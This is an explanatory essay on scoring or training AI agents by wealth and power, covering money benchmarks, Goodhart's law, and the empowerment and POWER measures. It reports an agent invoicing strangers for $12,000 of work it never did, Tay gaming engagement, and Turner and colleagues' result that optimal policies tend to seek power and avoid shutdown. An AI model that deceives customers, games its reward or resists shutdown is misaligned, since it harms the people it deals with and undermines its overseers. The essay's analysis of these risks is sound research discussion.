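# Wealth and Power as Real-World Scores for AI Systems

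## What a game supplies and the open world does not

AlphaZero is a program built by the AI company DeepMind that taught itself to play chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains how it learned. Its only objective was its score at the end of each game, which was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Capturing pieces or winning quickly added nothing to the score.

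Most tasks people want AI systems to do have no built-in score. Someone has to decide what it means to answer a company's mail or manage a warehouse well before anyone can compare two systems that do the job, or train one to improve. One suggestion is that land, money, possessions and influence over people and events already provide a usable score. On this view, developers could judge AI systems, and perhaps train them, by how much of these things the systems acquire. The suggestion borrows the idea of a score from games, where other things also have to be in place for a score to work.

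### What the rules of chess supply

A score is a number that comes from a stated procedure and ranks outcomes as better or worse for a player. AlphaZero started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network, a large adjustable formula, produced a probability for every move and a forecast *v* of the final result. After each game, the program adjusted the network to shrink the squared gap between the forecast and the actual result *z*, (*z* − *v*)². If the forecast is +0.6, a win (*z* = 1) gives a penalty of 0.4², or 0.16, while a loss (*z* = −1) gives 1.6², or 2.56, and a much larger correction. The full training formula had two more terms, one that pulled the network's move probabilities towards the results of a look-ahead search and one that kept its parameters small. But the program's information about which positions were better ultimately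 came from the results of games. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none of them.

The score was only part of what made this possible. The rules of chess also fix which moves are legal. Silver and colleagues represented the possible moves as a grid of 4,672 entries, and in each position the program set the probability of the illegal ones to zero, so AlphaZero never had to learn to avoid them. The rules also bring the game to an end, by checkmate or by a draw, for instance when a position has occurred three times or when fifty moves have passed without progress. The researchers added a limit of their own, cutting off training games that ran past a maximum length and counting them as draws. No move changes what a checkmate is worth, so the players cannot alter the scoring. Each new game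 starts from the same position, so AlphaZero could lose any number of games without starting the next one at a disadvantage.

Chess players can also see the whole board, but that matters less. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, yet a program named Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of play in January 2017, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Libratus's score was money, or at least chips with dollar values. Money works well as a score at a poker table because the rules fix every way a chip can pass from one player to another.

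### The same list in a shop

Researchers now give AI agents simulated shops to run. The law forbids some of what a shopkeeper might do, but nobody could list everything it allows. The shopkeeper can change a price, stock umbrellas, sublet the back room or start a rumour about the shop across the road. The shopkeeper can also break the law, for example by selling out-of-date milk as long as no inspector visits.

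A shop also doesn't finish the way a game does. Someone has to choose the date when the accounts close, and a shop that has sold off its stock and put off mending the roof will look healthy in December and poor in March. Profit is also easier to manipulate than the result of a chess game, because it depends on the value given to unsold coats and on whether the owner's unpaid evenings count as a cost, and the person running the shop has a say in both.

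A game can also be replayed, whereas a shopkeeper cannot rerun last Tuesday with cheaper bread. A chain with 500 branches can come closer by trying one price in half of them, though customers remember and competitors react. *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, an essay in the newsletter Understanding AI, notes that a Chinese government that wanted an AI to plan an attack on Taiwan could not stage practice invasions to collect data. Simulation is the usual substitute. The self-driving company Waymo said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. But Waymo needed the real miles to build a realistic simulator, and people are harder to simulate than roads, so a business would be harder to rehearse. Chess on a computer is still chess, but by the essay's account, driving a simulated car well is a different and probably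 easier problem than driving a real one.

An open environment has no complete list of allowed moves, no fixed end and no built-in score. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and Silver, who also worked on AlphaZero, concede that the agents that mastered games did not move from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. A self-driving car illustrates the difficulty. According to Quanta Magazine, its objective would have to include delivering the passenger promptly to the right place, obeying the law, and giving proper weight to human life in dangerous or uncertain situations. Someone has to decide how to weigh these goals against each other, and no highway code specifies how.

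Points in a game also differ from money because they lose their value when the game ends. Boing Boing's *Games matter because games don't matter, says a philosopher* (2026), on the work of the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, gives the example of bridge, where a trick in hearts earns 30 points and a trick in clubs 20, but the numbers mean nothing away from the table. In Science Friday's radio interview *We’re All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), Nguyen adds that players can take wild risks because the points evaporate when the game is over. A chess player who wins the first game does not start the second with an extra queen, but a shop that had a good year can use the money to open a second branch, hire a better lawyer, or sell below cost until the shop across the road closes. Wealth would therefore be an odd score, because the player can spend it on further moves, and some of those moves might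 change how accountants and courts count it.

### The argument from people

A supporter of wealth and power as scores can accept all of this and reply that people have no rulebook either, yet they still compare themselves. They notice who owns the bigger house, who earns more, who has the better art collection, and whose calls the minister returns. Much of this is on record, regardless of how anyone feels about it. A land registry records who owns a field, and a bank statement shows a balance. Such comparisons even work between people who never competed at the same thing, such as a dairy farmer and a film star.

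If wealth and power work as scores for very different people, they ought to work for machines too. An AI agent that starts with little of either and ends with a lot has had to cope with rivals, accidents and other people's plans, and no examiner had to guess beforehand which skills would matter. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test of this kind, which an AI would pass by turning $100,000 into $1 million (Fortune, 2023).

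The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a score requires a rulebook. How much it shows about AI depends on words that are easy to use loosely, especially "objective".

### Two meanings of "objective"

The noun "objective" means what an agent is built, trained or told to maximise. AlphaZero's objective was the result of the game. The adjective "objective" describes a measure that gives the same reading to anyone who applies the same procedure. The two meanings are largely unrelated. For example, anyone who counts the letter *e* in a novel will get the same total, but maximising that total would be a poor objective for a novelist. Profit may well be an objective measure, but the claim that it is a good objective needs a separate argument.

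The word "objective" is ambiguous in a second way. It can mean that measurers agree because they follow the same procedure, or that something is true whether or not anyone agrees. Every bridge scorer gives 30 points for that trick in hearts, but only because bridge players settled on 30, and they could have settled on 25. A one-kilogram bar of gold would keep its mass even if everyone forgot about it. The bar's price is objective in the ordinary sense, since every trader can read the same figure off the same screen, but it would disappear if people stopped buying and selling gold. Anyone who means the stronger sense has to say so explicitly, because "objective" on its own implies only that the measurers agree.

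People can also agree on a score simply because it is easy to count. Nguyen told Science Friday that metrics are very good at capturing what "we can all count together easily", but miss whatever takes judgement. Nguyen once asked a group of engineers who were building art-making AI how they defined good art. They were using Netflix's record of hours watched. Nobody in the room disputed the hours, but Nguyen objected that they measured addiction. The engineers answered that they would gladly switch to a better large database if there was one.

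### Tests, targets and stand-ins

Developers can use a score for evaluation or as a reward. In evaluation, they use it to judge what an agent can do, without training the agent on it. AlphaZero's 100 games against Stockfish were an evaluation. A reward is a number that a system is trained to increase, as AlphaZero was with the results of the 44 million games it played before the match. Silver and Sutton call a reward grounded if it comes from events in the world rather than from a person's judgment of the agent's answer. For example, if an AI writes a cake recipe, the reward is grounded when somebody bakes the cake and reports whether it tasted good, but not when an expert only reads the recipe and marks it. Their long list of available signals includes profit, sales and income. It also includes "power", but between accuracy and distance, so they may mean physical power, measured in watts.

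A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. Chess programs relied on proxies for decades. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes their "evaluation function", which assigns a number to a position in the middle of a game to indicate how good it is, and so is not an evaluation in the sense above. The Stockfish that AlphaZero faced added up weighted features such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. This usually works well, but a player can win the opponent's queen and be in checkmate two moves later, and then the result of the game shows the mistake. An open environment has no final result that would show it. Much of the disagreement about wealth is over whether a fortune is more like the result of the game or more like captured pieces, which are only a proxy for winning.

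According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop tracking what people chose it to measure. Nguyen heard an example from a pastor whose church kept an internal leaderboard of baptisms. The pastors grew competitive, and this one noticed that he was giving peppier sermons to draw people in and paying less attention to his congregation's spiritual growth. The usual machine example is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to engage people. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that Tay found racist insults were the best way to do that, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Hostile users had also been feeding Tay such material, so the sermons are probably the clearer example.

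The last two terms are instrumental and final goals. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to get something else, and a final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. In chess, opening a file for a rook is an instrumental goal, and winning is the final goal. Money can be either. It is an instrumental goal for someone who needs it to pay next month's rent, and close to a final goal for a miser who hoards it.

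### Three questions about any proposed score

These terms let us split the proposal to score AI systems by wealth and power into three questions, and a quantity can pass one and fail another.

Wealth may be hard to measure consistently, since two accountants with the same ledgers may value a shop differently. Influence looks harder to measure, because a law that a lobbyist wanted might have passed without the lobbyist's help.

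Wealth may not rank outcomes as we would. A shop that sells fake medicine can earn more than an honest pharmacy, and few people would accept that ranking, even though accountants might agree exactly on what each earned. People also differ over which outcomes are better, as a landlord and a tenant sometimes will.

A score may no longer give the same ranking once an agent pursues it. A shop's revenue may be a fair guide to how well it serves the neighborhood while the manager is thinking about the neighborhood. If the owner starts paying the manager by revenue alone, the guide may get worse. The owner cannot tell from the old accounts by how much, because they date from before anyone had a reason to push the number up. This problem matters most when the score is used as a reward, but it can also affect evaluation. Even if nobody trains the agent on the score, developers who see a rival ahead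 on a well-known test will look for training methods that close the gap, which makes the score a target.

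## The case for money as the score

People already use money to compare very different things. An insurer puts a value on both a broken wrist and a flooded kitchen, and a company's accounts add lorries to patents. Those who want to score AI systems by money can give four reasons. Money measures unlike things in one unit. A sale is harder to fake than a good rating because the buyer has to give something up. Earning money takes many skills at once. The score also has no maximum, because it is always possible to earn more.

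People use these reasons to support different proposals. Mustafa Suleyman proposes money as a test of what an AI can do, while David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to learn from signals such as profit, which would make money a reward. The economist Michael Jensen and the legal scholar Richard Posner wrote about companies and courts, but they developed the argument for a common unit in more detail than anyone has for AI.

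### One unit for unlike things

Jensen asked in 2001 what a company's managers should try to maximise. Under stakeholder theory, they should look after everyone with an interest in the firm, including employees, customers and communities as well as investors. Jensen complained that the theory's supporters refuse to say how much of one group's interest a manager should give up for another's. If a shop closes on Sundays, for example, the staff may be pleased and the customers annoyed. Without a rule for weighing one group's interest against the other's, the manager can defend either opening or closing, and the owner can never show that the choice was wrong. Such managers have, in Jensen's phrase, "no clear way to keep score", so nobody can hold them to account.

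Jensen wanted each firm to maximise its total market value instead. Market value is a better score than one year's profit because buyers pay for the profits they expect later. For example, a buyer who has a shop surveyed will offer less if the roof has been neglected.

Anyone who has to trade one good thing against another needs a single scale, but it doesn't have to be money. A hospital could use the number of patients cured. Jensen chose market value because, he argued, two hundred years of economics imply that society does best when every firm maximizes it. He attached two conditions, which are that there are no monopolies and no externalities (costs that fall on people outside the sale, such as the neighbors of a smoky factory). An agent trying to get as rich as possible has a motive to break both conditions, since monopolies are profitable and so is making other people bear its costs.

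In *Utilitarianism, economics and legal theory*, Posner (1979) proposed judging legal rules by whether they increase a society's wealth, meaning the dollar value of everything in it, measured by what people would pay for a thing or demand before giving it up. Utilitarians think the best rule is the one that produces the most happiness, but Posner held that wealth maximisation offers "a firmer basis for a normative theory of law" (quoted in Baciu, *A Modest Critique of Posner's Wealth Maximization Normative Theory*).

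Suppose a court has to decide whether planes may land at night near a town. A utilitarian judge would have to weigh lost sleep against missed connections, and no instrument measures either. A judge who followed Posner would compare how much each side would pay. If the airlines would pay $3 million a year for night landings and the residents would pay $2 million for quiet, the planes may land. The method gives an answer, but the answer depends on how much money the residents have. A richer town that slept just as badly might offer $4 million and win. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further and argued that wealth has no value in itself.

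Posner's measure also differs from an agent's bank balance. A burglar who steals a television gets richer, but society doesn't, and it gets slightly poorer if someone has to replace a broken window. Posner's argument therefore supports using money to add up everyone's gains and losses, but it doesn't support ranking people or machines by their own wealth.

### What a buyer adds

A user can give a chatbot's answer five stars without spending anything. Somebody who pays $20 for a candle has $20 less to spend on other things, and presumably wanted the candle more than any of them. That is a good reason to trust sales over ratings, but it doesn't apply to every signal from the world. Silver and Sutton also count likes, which take only one click, among their grounded rewards.

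A recent experiment shows how the buyer's consent can protect the score. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how Bottleneck Labs gave seven AI agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. One agent, running Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Its revenue was still zero, because an agent can write an invoice on its own but needs somebody else to pay it. The protection may be weaker than this suggests, because Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately and some of the strangers might otherwise have paid.

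Buyers also pay for things they would have refused if they had known more. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a competition in which AI models start real companies and try to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the organisers banned cold outreach, such as unsolicited sales emails, and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. They also banned selling anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot. Andon Labs therefore first decided which kinds of sale should count, rather than treating every payment as proof that the agent had done something useful.

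### Many skills and no top mark

Mao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *DeliveryBench*, argue that an agent fit for the real world should be able to earn a profit and support itself. They built simulated cities where AI agents work as food couriers, and scored them by net profit:

*P* = *E*<sub>base</sub> + *E*<sub>rating</sub> − *C*

Here *E*<sub>base</sub> is the pay for completed deliveries, *E*<sub>rating</sub> is a bonus for qualities such as punctuality and fresh food, and *C* covers costs such as recharging a scooter or renting a car. A courier that chooses good orders but lets its scooter's battery run flat will deliver them late or not at all, and one that keeps the battery charged but takes a long route with ice cream will lose its bonus. Both mistakes reduce the same number, so the examiner does not need to score battery care and route planning separately. The models that Mao and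 colleagues tested in 2025 earned far less than human players, and one of their errors was failing to recharge the scooter.

A developer cannot see from the single number which skill was missing. Mao and colleagues also recorded how often agents delivered on time, how often they ran out of something they needed, and how customers rated them. They had to choose the size of the bonus, so the researchers set the exchange rate between speed and fresh food in their simulated cities. In a real city, restaurants and customers would set it, which is an argument for testing agents outside the simulator.

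Unlike an exam, money has no maximum score, which makes it better for comparing strong systems. Two systems that answer every question correctly get the same exam score, but one may still earn more than the other. In practice, something else usually limits earnings. In DeliveryBench, for example, a courier works for two virtual hours with a fixed number of open orders, so even a perfect courier could complete only a limited number of deliveries.

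Money works less well as a score when every model loses money. In Make Me a Million-Bench, three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and all fifteen businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models. Over those 77 hours, the ranking mostly reflected how little each model spent, and the model that found the most customers came second. A longer run might reverse the order, since new businesses often lose money at first, but someone would have to decide how long it should last.

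### Suleyman's test

Suleyman thought that chatbots had made the Turing test obsolete. In that test, a person tries to tell from a text conversation whether the other party is a machine, so a system can pass by imitating people well. "We also care about what it can do," Suleyman wrote in a passage quoted in Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023). Suleyman's proposed replacement gives an AI $100,000 and asks it to reach $1 million by selling online. The AI has to invent a product, write a business plan, find manufacturers and list the item for sale. Success is meant to show that it can set goals, plan, and carry out a long and complicated task. Suleyman calls this ability "artificial capable intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*. The proposal does not involve training an AI on its earnings.

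Suleyman repeated the challenge in January 2026 and added that the AI must make the money legally. The addition is sensible, but it means the final balance is no longer the whole score, because somebody also has to check how the AI made the money.

The test's retail requirement also helps by ruling out gambling. Suppose an agent with no skill stakes its $100,000 on an event with a one-in-ten chance, at fair odds. One time in ten it ends up with $1 million. No series of fair bets can give it a better chance, because the average result has to stay at $100,000. But if ten such agents try this independently, the chance that at least one reaches $1 million is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A single AI millionaire is therefore weak evidence of ability unless we know how many others tried and how the winner made its money.

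Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, a newsletter article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, claims that an AI has already shown this is possible. It quotes Suleyman calling a tenfold return "a pretty good measure of performance and capability". The example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey released on the social network X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. The chatbot then promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and its wallet rose above $1 million in value. That is a twentyfold gain, but the chatbot did not design a product or deal with a manufacturer. The example also leaves out chatbots whose coins failed.

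In the trial with the stake closest to Suleyman's, Andon Labs gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a debit card and a shop in San Francisco, and told it to turn the money into a profitable business. After about four months Luna had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had burdens that an online seller would avoid, including a $7,500 monthly lease and three human employees to manage. The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench sold online, but with a hundredth of the money and for just over three days. The seven agents at Bottleneck Labs had 72 hours and earned no revenue.

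In 2023 Suleyman expected an AI to pass the test within two years, but none had publicly done so by early December 2026. Metatrends reports a later forecast of 2027. The failures are not conclusive, since none of these trials gave an agent $100,000, an online shop and several months to build a business.

A proper attempt would also need firmer accounting rules. The Decoder describes the target as a $1 million profit, which would leave $1.1 million in the account, while Fortune describes turning $100,000 into $1 million, a profit of $900,000. Counting the cost of running the AI could make a much bigger difference. At Bottleneck Labs, that cost came to around $2,800, nearly eight times the $360 the agents spent on real-world transactions.

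### A profit threshold for general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used money to decide when OpenAI would have built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. For years, the two companies' agreements would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) observes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract with such a clause needs a more concrete definition than the charter's.

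In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on an agreement the companies had made the year before. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The $100 billion figure came from what investors could claim, not from a theory of intelligence. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 aimed for a $92 billion return on about $13 billion. If the investors had negotiated half as much, the same AI systems would have counted as AGI at $50 billion.

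Even with a dollar figure, the companies would have needed to make a judgment, because an *ability* to make profits is a forecast and can't be audited the way past profits can. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. Counting only past profits would have missed a very capable system if its owner sold it below cost. Reports differ on how the profit condition fitted with the charter's definition. The Decoder describes it as an additional requirement, while Futurism describes a separate declaration of "sufficient AGI". Futurism also reports that some Microsoft executives had considered the AGI clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start.

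Under a later agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not identify the panel's members, give its criteria or define AGI. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the panel would have considered profits.

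The panel's role did not last long either. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to it would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap, and that its license would last through 2032. Willison takes this to be the end of the AGI clause. Microsoft said the new terms were more predictable, and did not say the profit test had failed. Still, two companies with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake chose fixed dates. They also kept a cap on the payments, which an accountant can check without assessing a system's intelligence.

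### Money as a reward

Using earnings to train an agent is riskier than using them to test it. If an agent sells fake medicine during a test, the evaluator can throw out the result. If it does so in training and nobody notices, the sale raises its reward and makes the agent more likely to sell fake medicine again.

Silver and Sutton think agents should learn from grounded rewards anyway, because human judges limit what agents can learn. When experts rate an AI's suggestion before anyone has tried it, the AI cannot learn a strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling". For example, an experienced retailer might give a low rating to a strange window display that would have filled the shop. An agent that learned from the shop's takings could find out that the display worked.

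They also cite a more ambitious version of the point about skills, the hypothesis that pursuing even one simple reward very effectively in a complex environment might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because success would require so many abilities. An agent that had to keep raising a shop's income would need to learn some bookkeeping, a good deal about people and perhaps a little about the weather. Suleyman's test would check whether an agent already has such skills, whereas on this hypothesis the agent would develop them by pursuing money.

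Most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from games, simulators and formal mathematics, where an agent can easily try again. AlphaZero learned chess from the results of 44 million games, while a shop that closes its books monthly produces twelve results a year. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could learn a "world model", which predicts the consequences of its actions, including the reward, and use it to compare plans before acting. The agent would correct the model as real results came in. That would help, but the agent would be relying on its own forecast of how customers behave.

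Silver and Sutton concede that a single fixed signal does not seem to suit a general-purpose AI that people can steer, and they do not recommend telling an agent to maximise profit and leaving it alone. They sketch a scheme in which a second neural network turns signals from the world into one number, which the agent learns to increase. The user states a goal, and the network selects or combines signals to fit it. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The user then says how satisfied they are with the results, and the network adjusts which signals it uses.

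Suppose an agent sets prices for a bakery, and the network starts by counting only profit. In one week the agent makes $1,000 and 40 regular customers return. The next week it raises prices and makes $1,200, but only 20 return. The second week scores higher. The owner complains about the missing regulars, and the network begins to add 20 points for each one who comes back. The first week would now score 1,000 + 20 × 40 = 1,800, and the second 1,200 + 20 × 20 = 1,600, so the agent learns to prefer the lower prices. A real network could combine the signals in a more complicated way, but it would still need an exchange rate between customers and dollars. Jensen said managers lacked such a rate. Here it comes from the owner's complaints, even if the owner never names a figure.

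In this scheme, money is one signal among many, and the user's satisfaction ranks above it. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes their suggestion that agents in continuous contact with the world could notice unintended harm and adjust, and that slow processes such as medical trials would limit how fast they improve. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is unconvinced and expects capable agents trained this way to deceive their users. Even with an honest agent, the correction depends on what the user notices; the baker will notice when the regulars stop coming, for example, but may never hear about the rumour that closed the bakery across the road.

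## The case for power as the score

Money is useful because of what its owner can do with it. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, give the example of two people whose bus breaks down on the way to the airport, only one of whom can pay for a taxi. The money helps only because it lets that person change plans. On this view, a bank balance is a proxy for how much an agent can do, and it might be better to measure that directly.

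Using power as the score would cover cases that money misses. An AI agent with the password to a company's payroll may be able to do a great deal even if it owns nothing. Scoring power might also spare developers from assigning dollar values to things like a bakery's regular customer, which using money as a reward seemed to require. Because the score would measure what an agent is able to do, nobody would have to specify what it should do.

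Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv set out to build a measure of this kind in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They had noticed that animals compete for status, that people and states compete for money and power, and that good players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available. In each case, the winner has more options. They suggested that someone who doesn't know what to do should pick actions that lead to "higher status, more power, money and control". *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) adds becoming a gang leader and keeping a healthy blood sugar level to the list of things the measure was meant to unify.

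### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues borrowed their mathematics from the theory of communication. They treated an agent's actions as a message that the agent sends into the world, and its later observations as the message that comes back. If different actions lead to recognisably different results, the results carry information about the actions. Empowerment is the largest amount of such information, in bits, that the agent could send:

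*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

Here *A* is a sequence of *n* actions, and *S*′ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. *I* is the mutual information, which is how much knowing *S*′ reduces uncertainty about *A*. The maximum is over all the probability distributions from which the agent could draw *A*. Engineers use the same quantity, called channel capacity, to measure how much information a telephone line can carry.

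The formula becomes simple when each action has only one possible result. The mutual information is the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the action, and in this case none remains. If there are *k* distinct results, the uncertainty is greatest when all are equally likely, and it is then log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits. An agent with two possible results therefore has 1 bit of empowerment, and an agent with eight has 3 bits. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has 0 bits.

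Unreliable results lower empowerment. Suppose a baker can order rye or wheat flour, but the mill sends the wrong one a tenth of the time. The baker's empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. If the mill ignores the order and chooses the flour by coin toss, it falls to zero, although the baker still receives both kinds of flour.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, stress that the empowerment formula covers only what an agent could do, so an agent that does nothing may score highly. That fits the ordinary idea of power fairly well, since a minister who could close a factory is powerful even if it stays open.

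The score depends on which parts of the world the sensors register. Klyubin and colleagues imagined an agent on an endless grid that can stay put or move to any of the four neighbouring squares. After five steps it can be on any of 61 squares, so its score is log<sub>2</sub> 61, or 5.93 bits. They then added a box that the agent could push. When the sensor registered the positions of both the agent and the box, an agent close to the box scored up to 7.79 bits, or about 221 distinguishable results. When the sensor registered only the agent's position, the score was 5.93 bits wherever the agent started, even though it could push the box just as well.

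Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as a different result. In *Empowerment*, another paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It doesn't if only the visible page matters, but it does if the feeling in one's hands matters too. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) puts this decision into the formula as a matrix that selects the parts of the world the agent seeks to control. A shopkeeper's power to start a rumour, for example, would count if the description of the world included the neighbours' opinions, but not if it listed only the cash in the till.

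The scores also depend on how many steps the agent is allowed. When Klyubin and colleagues scored the squares of a 100-square maze, the scores ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits with one step and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits with ten. Given enough steps, an agent could reach all 100 squares from anywhere, so every square would score log<sub>2</sub> 100, or 6.64 bits, and the measure would no longer rank them. Changing the number of steps can also reverse a ranking. For example, a shopkeeper who spends all the shop's cash on a lease for bigger premises can do less this month but more in two years.

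Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) object in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that any choice of horizon, the number of steps ahead at which empowerment is measured, is arbitrary. Looking infinitely far ahead doesn't always help, since in one of their examples empowerment keeps changing depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even. They also found positions with equal empowerment at every horizon even though one gave the agent more control over what happened along the way.

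### POWER

Turner and colleagues started from goals instead of observations. In their model, the world is a finite set of states, and a goal is a list that gives each state a reward. An agent in state *s* collects the reward there, moves, collects the next one, and so on. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>. *V*\*(*s*) is the total that a perfect player with a given goal would collect from *s* onwards. The measure, which they write in capitals, is:

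POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The formula averages over many possible goals. It subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward in the starting state, because the agent had no choice about starting there. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over many steps into roughly an average per step, which keeps the answer on the same scale as the rewards.

If an agent can move to any of *k* end states and must then stay there, its best choice is the one with the largest reward, *M*. After the starting reward, it collects γ*M* + γ²*M* + … = γ*M*/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves *M*, so POWER is the average value of *M*. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that all *k* rewards are below some value *x* is *x*<sup>*k*</sup>, so the average is *k*/(*k* + 1).

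| End states within reach | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.94 |

The two measures rank these positions the same way, but they can disagree when chance is involved. A coin toss between having one reachable end state and having sixteen gives higher average empowerment than a guaranteed three, 2 bits against 1.58. But it gives lower average POWER, 0.72 against 0.75, because the sixteenth option adds very little for most goals.

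POWER has no fixed horizon, but the discount rate has a similar effect. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is or visit a second state that it must leave immediately. If only the next step matters, POWER is close to 2/3, as it is for a free choice between two end states. If the distant future counts almost as much as the present, POWER falls to about 7/12, because the agent can spend at most half its time in the second state.

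The choice of goals to average over matters more. If each end state has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, a choice between two gives a POWER of 0.19 instead of 0.67. If every goal rewards being switched off, that state has the highest possible POWER. Levinstein and Rushing make the same point with the US presidency. A president can affect carbon emissions and get a good dinner at any hour, but would struggle to play professional baseball or avoid the press. The office's power in this sense depends on which goals the observer thinks people are likely to have.

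Turner and colleagues gave a partial answer by comparing two states, one of which gives an agent more options. The futures open to the agent in that state include a copy of those open to it in the other, apart from the names of the states. For any set of goals, they considered every variation made by swapping which states get which rewards. They proved that the state with more options has the higher POWER in at least as many variations as it has the lower. They also proved that, under similar conditions, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown are the best policies for most goals.

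Most agents would not necessarily choose the position with more POWER. In one of the paper's examples, a longer route leads to three end states and has a POWER of 3/4, while a shorter route leads to only two of those states and has a POWER of 2/3. The longer route is worth taking only if the third end state is the best one, which is true for a third of goals. The choice is similar to one between a long course that qualifies someone for three trades and a short course that qualifies them for two.

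### Estimating the empowerment of language models

These examples have few enough states to list, but an AI agent that browses the web has far too many, and it reads about them in words that vary from page to page. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents a way to estimate empowerment from records of what an agent read and did. The paper proposes this as an evaluation that would work without anyone writing tasks or marking answers.

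"Effective empowerment" is a slight variation on standard empowerment. It averages over what an agent actually does instead of taking the best it could do. A model that could log in to a website but never tries gets no credit for that ability, so the score measures competence more than potential.

The method picks a moment in the record and a later moment, a random number of steps ahead. A language model turns the text from both into short lists of numbers. The method then trains a network to pick out the true later text from decoys taken from other runs. The network does this once with only what the agent had just read, and once with the agent's next action included. The average difference between the two scores is the estimate. If including the action doesn't improve the score, the action probably made little difference to what came later.

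Song and colleagues first tried the method on two text games small enough for the true values to be computed: a five-by-five grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. The estimates ranked the positions in nearly the right order, with a Spearman correlation between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. An agent shut in between fixed boxes scored very low, and one that could push its boxes aside scored highest.

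They also reworded the descriptions so that the same position appeared in many different sentences. Simple counting fails here because it treats each sentence as a new state. On the grid, the typical error was 0.30 bits for counting and 0.05 bits for the new method. The Tower of Hanoi results were less consistent. In one comparison with reworded descriptions, the average estimate was 0.025 bits when the true value was 0.295.

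Some theory suggests that empowerment should go with success. If possible goals are spread evenly over the states, and a few other assumptions hold, high empowerment guarantees at least a certain average reward. In the games, empowerment and reward rose and fell together. Stopping a model from reasoning step by step cut its empowerment on the grid from 0.19 bits to 0.01 and lowered its reward too.

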